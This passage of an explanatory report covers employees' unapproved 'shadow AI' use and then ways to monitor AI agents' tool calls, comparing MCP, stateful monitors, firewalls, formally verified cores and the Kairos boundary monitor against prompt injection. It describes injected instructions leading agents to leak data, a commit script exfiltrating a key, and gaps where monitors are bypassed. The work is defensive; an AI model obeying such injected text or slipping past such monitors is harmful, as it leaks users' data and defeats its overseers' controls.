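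*Detecting Shadow AI* reports that one organisation in five had a breach due to shadow AI, but doesn't mention that the study covered only organisations that had suffered a data breach. Without a comparison group of organisations without breaches, the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

Two 2025 publications give very different figures for the added cost of shadow AI. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) puts the extra cost of a breach at $670,000 for organisations with a high level of shadow AI. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) gives an average added cost of $200,000 per shadow AI incident, which is roughly the difference between the average cost of breaches that involved shadow AI ($4.63 million) and that of all breaches ($4.44 million).

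In 2026 the same gap was $400,000. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $5.39 million, and all breaches averaged $4.99 million. That gap understates the difference between breaches with and without shadow AI, because the overall average includes both. If 43 per cent of the breaches involved shadow AI, the other 57 per cent must have averaged about $4.69 million, a difference of about $700,000.

These findings don't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because a company that has lost track of its software probably has more shadow AI and also takes longer to clean up after any breach. ComplexDiscovery points out that the study looks at each factor in isolation, and that its cost figures are extrapolated rather than taken from financial records. Each year's sample has different companies, chosen by judgement rather than at random. The jump from 20 to 43 per cent could therefore reflect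 more AI use, a different set of companies, or investigators who now ask about AI. IBM also sells products that the findings favour.

Individual cases give clearer evidence of cause, but they don't show how common the harm is. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Netskope's average customer now detects staff sending data to AI apps against company policy 223 times a month. Source code accounts for 42 per cent of these violations and regulated data, such as health or financial records, for 32 per cent. Half the organisations have no enforceable data policy for these apps, so the real number is probably higher.

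### Why staff do it

Most shadow AI use is for ordinary work. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review focused on critical infrastructure, lists drafting, summarising, coding, data analysis and customer messages among the usual purposes. Workers often have no approved tool for these tasks. In a survey reported by Human Resources Director, 52 per cent of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools, or only free public ones.

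Some people use other AI tools even when they have an approved one. Netskope found that the share of AI users who switch between personal and company accounts rose from 4 to 9 per cent in a year. It takes this as a sign that the company versions lack convenience or features people want.

Other workers don't know their employer's rules on AI. Only two in five workers in the Melbourne survey said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it had one. According to Colleges4us (2026), a study of US higher education by the association Educause found that 94 per cent of staff used AI tools but only 54 per cent knew of their institution's policies.

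Time pressure probably contributes, but the evidence is weaker. The Melbourne researchers found a correlation of 0.31 between strain at work and what they call complacent use of AI, which includes relying on its answers without checking them. That correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, and complacent use is not the same as unapproved use. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* lists convenience as a motive in 60 per cent of breaches where insiders misused their access. A typical example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to keep working at home.

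Managers often know about unapproved AI use and approve of it. In the Cybernews survey, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools, and executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools themselves. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to prefer speed to AI security controls. A handler whose manager also uses unapproved tools has little reason to take the written rule against them seriously.

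Security researchers described this pattern long before chatbots. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse used a questionnaire and 30 interviews to study how people used passwords at work. People with too many passwords wrote them down, and teams that worked on shared files shared their passwords because individual ones didn't suit the way they worked. Security departments told staff little about the threats, so staff guessed which information was sensitive. Adams and Sasse concluded that much of the insecure behaviour came from badly designed rules and poor communication rather than carelessness.

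Adam Beautement, Sasse and Mike Wonham developed the idea further in *The Compliance Budget* (2008), after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. They argued that people weigh the effort of following a rule against its benefits, and that the effort adds up across rules. Each person will tolerate a limited amount. Once they have used up this budget, they start to look for ways around the rules, even ones they would otherwise have accepted.

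Suppose a claims handler already deals with three log-ins, an awkward system for encrypted email and a weekly security quiz. The insurer's new AI gateway is slow and sometimes refuses harmless letters. The handler might tolerate the gateway on its own, but it adds to these other demands, and a free chatbot is available in the browser. The theory implies that the insurer could get more people to use its gateway by dropping the quiz. Seventeen interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is, but the idea explains why a reasonable rule may fail in one company and work in another.

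### Bans, blocks, better tools and training

The Melbourne survey provides what looks like the strongest evidence against bans. Among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI, 67 per cent reported breaches such as uploading company information to public tools, compared with 56 per cent where a policy guided AI use and 33 per cent where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

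These figures can't show whether bans reduce uploads of company data, because they cover only people who use AI. Suppose that at a company with no policy, 60 of 100 workers use AI and 20 of them upload company data. At a company of the same size with a ban, only 15 might use AI, and 10 of them upload data. The share of AI users who upload data is twice as high at the company with the ban (67 per cent, compared with 33), but half as many people upload it. Companies may also introduce bans because employees have already uploaded sensitive data, as Samsung did.

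The survey suggests that rules may deter some people. About 27 per cent of workers never used AI at work, and 14 per cent of those said one reason was that the tools weren't approved or allowed. That is about 4 per cent of all workers. Only 6 per cent said their employer had a ban, so the effect may not be trivial.

Netskope says that 90 per cent of organisations block at least some AI apps, and that the average organisation blocks ten. It considers blocking very effective, because the number of AI apps it tracks grew fivefold in a year while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. But most people may never have wanted more than a few apps, and Netskope has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells blocking tools. Blocking can also push a determined employee to use AI on a private phone.

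The evidence for approved alternatives is better, though not experimental. Netskope found that the share of AI users with company-managed accounts rose from 25 to 62 per cent in a year, while the share using personal apps fell from 78 to 47 per cent. In Europe, the share with managed accounts rose from 28 to 72 per cent and the share using personal apps fell from 79 to 43 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*.

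Although the share of AI users on personal accounts fell, the number of people using them does not seem to have fallen. The number of AI users in Netskope's average organisation tripled over the same year, so a company that began with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal apps, would now have 300, with 141 on personal apps. In Europe, the share of staff who actively use AI rose from 35 to 65 per cent. That works out at about 28 personal-account users per 100 staff both before and after. Company accounts seem to have taken in most of the new users.

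The choice of tool may also matter. Akamai found that people used corporate identities for over 90 per cent of conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy for their staff, but for less than 40 per cent in ChatGPT. Epoch AI found that 76 per cent of employed AI users with a subscription from their employer used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38 per cent of those on free plans. Employers may give subscriptions to the people who need them most, so this doesn't prove that subscriptions change habits.

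Nobody seems to have tested whether training reduces shadow AI. The nearest good evidence concerns phishing, where attackers send fake messages to trick staff. Grant Ho and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), ran a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a US hospital system. Over eight months and ten simulated attacks, trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7 per cent lower than untrained staff. Training about AI might work better where people don't know the rule, since one clear page could tell them, but it is unlikely to help Ben, who already knows it.

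The insurer should probably provide a good approved tool first, then explain in plain words what staff may put into it, and only then block the alternatives. If it blocks first, it loses goodwill while staff still have no other tool to use. Verizon's contributors report that a few individuals commit a large share of policy violations, and Netskope reports that in the average organisation only 3 per cent of AI users break data policies in a given month. The insurer could therefore start by asking those few people what they were trying to do, which might teach it more than another course for all four hundred handlers would.

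### The precedent of unrecorded messages

US financial regulators have used heavy fines against a similar problem. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep copies of the messages they send and receive about their business for at least three years. But many bankers discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, and their firms kept no copies.

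In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million. The firm admitted to the SEC that its employees had often discussed business on personal devices from at least January 2018 to November 2020. Its policies forbade this, but managing directors and other senior supervisors did it too. The SEC said the missing records had hindered several of its investigations.

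The regulators then turned to the rest of the industry. In September 2022 the SEC announced more than $1.1 billion in penalties against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced more than $710 million. By the autumn of 2024 the SEC had brought cases against more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. The SEC also rewarded firms that came forward. Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that reported and corrected its own violations, paid no penalty in September 2024.

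The fines changed what firms do. Many hired compliance consultants as part of their settlements, and some gave staff texting apps that archive messages automatically. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had penalised individual employees, some by more than $1 million.

Much less is known about what the staff do. The regulators have not published a measure of how many business messages went unrecorded before and after the fines. The number of enforcement cases doesn't show whether the fines worked. The long run of later cases includes many about messages from before the main wave of penalties, and a fall in new cases could instead mean that staff had become better at hiding their messages or that regulators had moved on to other things.

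Regulators would find it harder to do the same for AI. Investigators may find a copy of a text message on the other person's phone, but when a handler uses a chatbot on a personal account, the only other copy is with the provider, which may delete it. Most employers have no general duty to keep their staff's prompts, although ComplexDiscovery notes that prompts and answers can count as business records, depending on their content and who controls them.

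## What do checks on an agent's tool calls cover?

A claims handler can bypass the gateway by using a private phone, but an agent can act only through the tools its harness gives it. Each tool call starts with a request that another program can read, so the insurer has a better chance of checking all of its agents' requests than all of its staff's prompts. Whether this covers everything the agents do depends on how much the requests reveal.

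### The path of one tool call

Suppose a handler asks the claims agent to email a claimant about missing documents. The harness sends the request to the model along with a list of tools, giving each tool's name, description and arguments. The model replies with a few lines of structured text that name the email tool and supply an address, a subject and a message. At this point the agent hasn't sent anything. The harness reads the text and passes the arguments to the program behind the tool. That program logs in to the mail server with the insurer's credentials and sends the message. The harness then adds the program's output, perhaps just "sent", to the text that the model reads before its next step.

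The insurer can put a check at every handover on this path. Its gateway can hold back the tool call when the model's response arrives. The harness can check the call before running it, or ask a separate server for a decision. The tool can reject an unknown address, the operating system can block the tool's network connection, and the mail server can reject the message. A check near the model can use the handler's request and the whole conversation, but it has to infer the call's effects from its text. A check at the mail server can establish exactly what is being sent, but usually can't determine why it is being sent.

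A tool's output also needs checking. If the agent reads an email, the output contains a stranger's text, and the model may follow instructions in that text as if they came from the handler. This is called prompt injection.

### What MCP leaves to others

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. With MCP, developers don't have to write a separate connector for every pairing of harness and tool. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet on the protocol's security, the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard.

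The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work between a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, here the claims assistant with its harness. The client is a connector inside the host, and the server offers the tools. *Tools* (2026), the MCP specification's page on tool use, describes how a tool call works. The client asks the server which tools it has, the model picks one, and the client sends a request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

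The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no separate component that decides whether a call should go ahead. Its specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves developers to build consent and access controls. A message format could hardly enforce consent, because a request can look the same whether or not the client asked the user first.

A developer could arguably follow the protocol with a host that runs every tool call without asking anyone. Words such as MUST and SHOULD have their formal meaning in the specification only when they are in capitals. Servers MUST validate inputs and control access, but the rule that a person should be able to refuse tool calls is only a SHOULD, and the sentence requiring hosts to obtain consent before using any tool has "must" in lower case.

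The server also supplies its own tool descriptions, so it could describe a tool that deletes files as read-only. Clients therefore have to treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists other weaknesses the NSA found in MCP systems, including poor approval workflows and limited audit logging.

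The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes it easier to add a checkpoint. According to the *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block the email tool without reading the rest of the message. Servers reject a request if its header and body don't match, which stops a client from labelling one tool as another. To check an email's recipient, a gateway normally still has to read the arguments.

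The same revision removed the protocol's sessions, which had grouped a client's calls. A gateway that used sessions to judge a call in light of earlier calls now needs another way to tell which calls belong to the same task. The revision also deprecated MCP's logging feature in favour of general-purpose logging tools, so the insurer has to arrange its own record-keeping.

### A monitor with a memory

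What came before often matters more than the call itself. An email to an outside address may be routine at nine o'clock and a leak at ten, after the agent has read a letter with hidden instructions. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a definition of a monitor that allows for this. It has three parts:

- an initial state s₀, which is what the monitor has on record at the start;
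- a decision function, which takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns "allowed" or "denied" together with a new state;
- an update rule, which changes the state after other events, such as the agent reading something.

A fixed table of permissions like Anderson's is the special case in which the state never changes.

In one of Dongol's examples, the state is the set of tools the agent may use. A version for the claims agent could start with s₀ = {claims, inbox, email}. The decision function allows a call if its tool is in the set and denies it otherwise. Because outsiders can write to the inbox, the update rule removes "email" from the set as soon as the agent reads anything there.

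| Request | Tools in the set before | Decision | Tools in the set after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the claim file | claims, inbox, email | Allowed | claims, inbox, email |
| Read the claimant's letter | claims, inbox, email | Allowed | claims, inbox |
| Send the claim file to an address in the letter | claims, inbox | Denied | claims, inbox |

The monitor only has to treat the inbox as an untrusted source. It doesn't have to detect the hidden instruction or even read the letter, so it avoids judging natural language, which makes many other monitors hard to analyse.

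Dongol proves that this kind of rule works under stated conditions. The proof compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. An agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have. If the insurer's plan is to send a claim's status to anyone who asks, that disclosure doesn't count against the agent, because the reference agent makes it too. Dongol shows that an agent is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor removes every tool that an injected instruction could call and never restores any of them. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

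If the monitor waits to remove the tool until the agent has read both the letter and the medical report, an injected call can go out before the removal. Removing the tool after the agent reads the letter but before it reads the medical report is also too late, since the agent may already have private data in memory from earlier work.

Under this rule, the claims agent can no longer reply to the letter it has just read. The definition doesn't count that loss, because the reference agent can't reply either. A monitor that denied every call would pass the test, so Dongol says that deployers must check separately whether the agent can still do its job. Deployers can start a new session that clears everything the model retains from the letter, after which the monitor may restore the email tool.

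The theorem applies only to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along. It also concerns only leaks, so it doesn't apply if a letter tricks the insurer's agent into paying a false claim without leaking anything.

Chinaei (2026), who proposes a monitor called ARM in *Causality Laundering*, argues that a refusal can reveal information. Dongol's theorem assumes that attackers can't see refusals. It also assumes complete mediation of both tool calls and reads of untrusted sources. That assumption fails if the agent has a browser that the monitor doesn't control, so the deployer has to check where the monitor is placed.

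### Four places for the check

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares four places to put checks on an agent's tool calls. A protocol gateway sits between the agent and its tool servers. A code library runs inside the agent's software and intercepts calls. A kernel monitor runs in the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files and network connections. With vendor integration, another company runs the agent and asks the customer's policy service for a decision before each action.

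| Placement | What the deployer has to trust | What the check can read | What it misses | Resistance to bypass, as Errico rates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Network settings that send all tool traffic through it | Tool names and arguments; the user's request only if the agent passes it on | Shell commands, local files, direct web requests and database connections | High |
| Code library | The agent's software to call the library every time | The user's request, the conversation, the agent's memory and each call | Any tool that runs through code without the library, including tools added later | Medium |
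| Kernel monitor | The operating system's kernel | Network connections, file access and new processes | The purpose of an action and the content of encrypted traffic | Very high |
| Vendor integration | The vendor to ask before every action | Whatever the vendor passes on | Any action for which the vendor doesn't ask | Depends on the vendor |

The placements that are hardest to bypass can read less than some others. A kernel monitor can detect that a program has connected to the mail server, but not whether the email answers a claimant or gives away a file. Errico therefore says that a kernel monitor alone can't meet the AARM specification, and recommends it as a backstop behind another placement. The insurer may have no choice of placement for an agent that runs on a vendor's machines, but it can still put a check in front of its own claims database, which the agent has to call to get the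 data.

AARM's own rules also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. One example denies an email to an outside address if the agent has already read personal data, even though the rules allow either action on its own. If nothing shows how sensitive a piece of data is, the monitor must treat the data as highly sensitive. The monitor can allow a call, deny it, change its arguments, refer it to a person, or defer the decision until it has more information.

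The ratings in the table are Errico's judgements, not measurements. The specification also isn't entirely consistent. It says deployers should not trust the agent's framework, the software around the model, yet it accepts a code library inside that framework as a sufficient monitor. A faulty or compromised framework might not call the library. The specification also forbids fail-open modes that skip the policy check, but its description of the library says deployers can configure the library to fail open. Deployers have to leave that option off to meet the specification.

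### A firewall and a set of combinations

Yuan, Su and Zhao built and tested a firewall for tool calls, described in *AEGIS: No Tool Call Left Unchecked* (March 2026). A code library intercepts each call and sends it to a server. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, including deeply nested text, and looks for 22 patterns associated with attacks, such as commands hidden in database queries. It then applies the deployer's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

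The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. These delays are small compared with a model's response time, which is usually at least a second.

The delay is the most convincing of these results, although a server in another building would add network time. The perfect score is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the 48 attacks from documented techniques, and their scanner looks for patterns of documented techniques, so the test shows that the firewall recognises the kinds of attack it was built for. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new variants. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of those an agent will meet,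 the firewall could still miss up to about 6 per cent of attacks, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The false positive rate also depends on the agent's work. All six false positives were legitimate database queries that used "or", which resembles a common attack. A claims agent that often searches for claims that are "open or reopened" could have a much higher rate than the 1.2 per cent in the test. Even at 1.2 per cent, an insurer whose agents make 5,000 harmless calls a day would have 60 wrongly stopped.

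Scanning calls one at a time doesn't catch calls that are harmless alone but harmful together. A July 2026 study tested a method that, before a session starts, combines the policies of all the tools an agent wants to use and keeps the strictest requirement from each. Adding a tool can only make the result stricter. In a test on 32 tools under 16 policies, the default mode, which keeps data of different sensitivity levels apart, blocked 79.2 per cent of policy pairs and 95.5 per cent of triples. A second mode, which lets an agent mix sensitivity levels as long as the data stays within a set boundary, blocked 42.5 per cent of pairs and 60.5 per cent of triples.

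Sixteen policies make 120 pairs and 560 triples. The default mode allows only 25 of the pairs and 25 of the triples, so an agent that needs tools under three different policies would usually be unable to start. The second mode allows 69 pairs and 221 triples.

These percentages measure strictness, so a high figure isn't necessarily good. A method that refused every combination would score 100 per cent. The count also gives equal weight to a combination that the insurer's agents need fifty times a day and one that nobody would ever use. To judge whether such a method is worth having, the insurer would need to run it on its own agents' tasks and count both the leaks it stops and the tasks it blocks.

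Small or constructed tests like these can show that a mechanism works as designed, and a single failure can reveal a flaw. But the insurer can't use such tests to estimate recall for its own agents, because attackers will choose their methods after the test. The tests also don't measure coverage. In the firewall test, every call went through the firewall. Yuan and colleagues say that the firewall doesn't protect against calls made outside the software that their library intercepts.

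### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every case in a defined set, including cases that nobody thought to test. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a monitor whose central part is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved properties of the same functions that decide on live calls, so there is no separate model that might differ from the running software.

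Their main example is a task in which an agent may email Alice the public parts of a private report, but only once. Before the email goes out, the core checks that the message contains only data labelled public and that it came from the tool that removes the private fields. It also checks that the recipient matches the address that a designated directory lookup returned, and that the agent hasn't used its one attempt. The core counts the attempt before the email tool runs, so a failed email still counts and the agent can't keep retrying.

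Shivakumar and colleagues proved, among other things, that the agent can't exceed its limits and that an address from any other tool can't replace the one from the directory. They also studied what happens when someone edits the permissions. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once and its second lets it delete file A once, so it can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, the agent can no longer complete this legitimate task in that order. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened one, and the agent can't then delete B. It can instead delete A a second time, which nobody intended.

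The researchers' checker checks whether an edit preserves every legitimate task. They tested it on 51 edits they had written, and it approved all 21 that preserved the tasks and none of the other 30. Approval doesn't mean an edit is safe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserves every old task but also permits a second email.

The proof covers the core but not the software around it. Python code translates the policies, passes each call to the core and then runs the tool. If that code ran a different call from the one the core approved, the proof would still be valid but would not protect the insurer. The deployer also has to trust the Lean compiler, any scanners that label data, and the directory that supplies Alice's address. These components all belong to the trusted computing base, along with the tools themselves. The proofs assume that the monitor handles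 one call at a time.

The core also can't check whether the rules express what the user wanted. In the basic version of the example, an agent could run an attacker's text through the tool that removes private fields and send the result to Alice, because the rule checked only which tool had produced the message. The researchers could block this with one more rule, but only after someone noticed it was missing.

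### Declared and actual actions

Agenra also relies on each tool's registration to list everything the tool does. In one of the researchers' tests, the registration for a tool that handles batches of files left out some of the tool's effects. The core applied its rules correctly to this incomplete description, so the monitor allowed a deletion that the registration didn't list.

The insurer can reduce this risk by giving its claims agent only narrow tools. A tool that sends a fixed letter to the address on a claim can't do much else, so the insurer can learn nearly everything the tool will do by checking the call. The insurer still has to examine the tool's code, but it can do so once, before any agent uses the tool.

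A coding agent needs much broader tools because it writes and runs programs. The tool call to run a program may contain only "run report.py". A check inside the harness can read that command, but Sistla and colleagues noted that it may not be able to predict from the command what the script will do. Errico lists shell commands among the actions that a protocol gateway doesn't cover. A code library in the harness intercepts the harness's calls, but not necessarily those made by a new program that the harness starts.

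Suppose a coding agent at the insurer makes 40 tool calls and the monitor checks all of them. Thirty-nine of the calls perform one action each, and the fortieth runs a script that reads 300 claim files and opens two connections to outside servers. The monitor has checked 100 per cent of the tool calls, but it has individually checked only 39 of the 341 actions the agent caused, or about 11 per cent. A log of tool calls would show 40 approved requests but no record of the 300 files being read.

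A monitor that checks only tool calls can allow or block a script, but it may have no record of what the script does once it starts. This is partly why Tether and *Kairos* check effects as well as requests.

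## What does checking at the system boundary add?

To cover what a script does once it starts, the insurer can run the whole agent in a closed environment and put a monitor at the exits.

### Three exits

*Kairos* describes a monitor of this kind for coding agents. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The microVM has three exits: a file channel to the user's working folder, a network channel, and a control channel that carries the task in and the agent's reply out. Any action the agent takes on the outside world must go through one of these channels. The monitor receives it as the same kind of event whether it began as a tool call, a typed command or a line in a script the agent wrote. Each event consists of the channel, the direction, the operation, the file or address concerned, and the content.

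A monitor at the boundary would receive all 341 actions that the coding agent caused in the earlier example, including the 300 file reads inside one script, as long as the files and servers are outside the microVM. It would also keep its log where the agent can't rewrite it.

A check at the system boundary doesn't depend on a developer's description of a tool. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, but whose code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a statistics service. A check that relied on the description would miss this outgoing request, but a monitor on the network channel would receive it.

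*Airlock* (2026) describes a commercial example, Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents and gives each one a supervisor outside its sandbox. Inside the sandbox, a small program with few privileges starts the agent, limits the file paths it can touch and passes all its network calls to the supervisor. The supervisor checks them against the policy, adds any credentials and opens the real connections itself. An outer barrier blocks every network path from the sandbox except the one to the supervisor, so a connection that escaped interception should still be unable to reach anything else.

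### Confinement and authorisation

Sending every action past a monitor is a separate job from deciding which actions to allow. *Kairos* uses the word "confinement" for the first job and "authorisation" for the second. It defines an effect as an outgoing event that others could observe, such as a changed file or a network request, and gives three guarantees of confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
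- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These three properties hold even if the agent is hostile, provided that the microVM has no other exits, the host machine and the monitor work correctly, and the company running the model doesn't help the attacker. They also hold if the monitor makes bad decisions, so a monitor that released every effect immediately would satisfy all three but provide no protection.

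Authorisation has no such guarantee. If the insurer allows its agent to email claimants, an agent that follows a hidden instruction can email the wrong claimant without exceeding any permission. A stricter sandbox could prevent that by cutting off the network, but Adam and colleagues expect users to disable such blanket restrictions quickly because they need the network for their work. The insurer therefore has to leave some outbound channels open and judge what passes through them. Kairos derives confinement from its design but can only measure authorisation in tests.

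### Release, refuse or defer

When an effect reaches the boundary, Kairos first consults a short policy written by the operator, here the insurer. The policy answers three questions in order:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient of a message or the command to run, come from a trusted source?
3. May the data in the effect go to this destination?

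If the answers to the last two questions are yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision. Only the steering values need a trusted source. Other values can come from untrusted sources, because a summary of an email, for example, has to contain some of the email's text. The monitor immediately releases a request that sends public data to an address the user named, but it defers the same request if the agent found the address in an email.

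The agent can keep working while an effect is deferred. If the effect is a change to a file, Kairos applies it to a copy that only the agent can read. If it is a request that changes something on an outside server, Kairos holds the request at the boundary and gives the agent a stand-in reply, as though the request had gone through. A request for information needs a real answer, so Kairos has to decide whether to allow it before sending it.

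From then on, the agent proceeds as if the monitor will approve the held effect. Its later effects may depend on that one, so Kairos holds them together and settles them as a group. It must settle them before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the environment.

Kairos leaves the decision on deferred effects to what the paper calls an oracle, which can be a person, another policy engine or a language model. In the tests, it was a separate model without tools that received the user's task, the policy, the agent's earlier events and the origin of each value. The oracle can release only what the policy deferred, so it cannot override a refusal. If the oracle fails or returns an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

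An example from the paper shows why the delay is useful. An agent sets up a software project by following a guide from an outside website. The guide includes a step that adds a script to run whenever the agent commits code (saves a version of it). Many legitimate guides include this step, so the change alone doesn't reveal an attack. Kairos defers the change and lets the agent continue. At the next commit, the script runs inside the closed environment and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle discards the script because there is now evidence of what it does.

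When Kairos refuses a held effect, it undoes the staged changes and notifies the agent. But it can't undo changes to the model's context, which may still contain a stand-in reply to a request that was never sent.

### What a monitor can enforce

A result in computer science explains why a monitor can enforce more rules if it is able to wait. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. It proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has a finite beginning σ′ such that every continuation of σ′ breaks it too. The monitor can therefore stop the program at σ′ without having to predict how the run would continue.

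In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It enters the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message. Dongol's rule that takes away an agent's email tool after the agent reads an untrusted letter works in much the same way.

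Other reasonable rules, such as one requiring a seller to deliver after a customer has paid, are not safety properties. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything else, but it can't make the seller deliver. Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping a program, because time keeps passing.

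Now suppose the insurer requires every payment to have a matching entry in its ledger. A run containing only a payment breaks the rule, but adding the ledger entry makes the run comply, so the rule isn't a safety property. When the agent attempts a payment, a monitor that can only stop the run must either allow it, and risk the agent crashing before it records the entry, or stop the agent, in which case no claim ever gets paid.

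In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a step and insert it later, which they compared to a database transaction. Such a monitor could hold the payment, wait for the ledger entry and then release both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce every "infinite renewal" property, provided that an empty run complies and a computer can check whether any finite run complies. With an infinite renewal property, an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. Under such a property, the insurer's agent may briefly have a payment without a ledger entry, as long as it keeps returning to a state where every payment has one. Infinite renewal properties include all safety properties and some non-safety properties.

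A monitor can't always pretend that an action has happened while it decides whether to allow it. If the decision to send an email depends on how the agent uses the reply, the monitor can't wait for that evidence, because the recipient won't reply until the email is sent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later built a related limit into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, which separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. Kairos has the same difficulty with requests for information, so it decides on them before they go out.

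The theory covers rules that somebody can write down exactly, so it doesn't settle whether an unfamiliar script is what the user wanted. Waiting helps with that judgment simply because the oracle has more evidence when it decides, though it can still misread that evidence.

### What deferral gained in tests

The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks for measuring prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which something the agent reads contains a hidden instruction. The researchers compared Kairos with several other defences, including Progent, which limits tool calls with a policy that a model derives from the task, and CaMeL, which turns the task into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

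| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% |

In the last two rows, a strict monitor that refuses anything the policy doesn't clearly allow stops about as many attacks as the monitor with deferral and the oracle, but lets the agent complete only half as many ordinary tasks. Nearly all the security therefore came from the policy, and deferral and the oracle made the agent usable again. The difference between 85.1 and 82.7 per cent is only two or three tasks in 97, and each configuration ran once, so it doesn't show that the monitor helps an agent complete more tasks.

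These figures are weak evidence about the boundary itself. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so there was no microVM for effects to leave. The researchers used an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event with the tool's name and arguments. At a real boundary the monitor receives only file operations and network requests, which are harder to write rules about, so the oracle would probably have to make more of the decisions. *Kairos* also notes that no existing benchmark builds an attack out of steps that are each legitimate alone, which is the kind of attack that waiting ought to help with most.

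On AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, 1.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with a published figure of 37.8 per cent for an undefended agent. But the agent also completed fewer of its tasks while under attack, 37.1 per cent compared with 55.5 per cent. Held effects seem to be the reason. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. An agent that works for hundreds of steps could lose more usefulness.

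A third benchmark, AutoDojo, uses an attacker that rewrites its text over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacker succeeded against Kairos in 8.8 per cent of 389 cases, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. Progent did about as well, at 7.7 per cent. The attacks that got past Kairos involved tasks where the user had told the agent to act on what a document said, as an insurer's agents are often told to do. In those cases, the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

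Kairos adds little delay. It added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, so the 341 actions in the earlier example would take roughly two-thirds of a second longer. The oracle adds more overhead because it is another model. It raised the number of tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for, by 17.7 per cent in ordinary runs and by 33.6 per cent under attack. The policy limited the increase in ordinary runs by releasing 83 per cent of the effects without consulting the oracle.

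### Labels that follow the data

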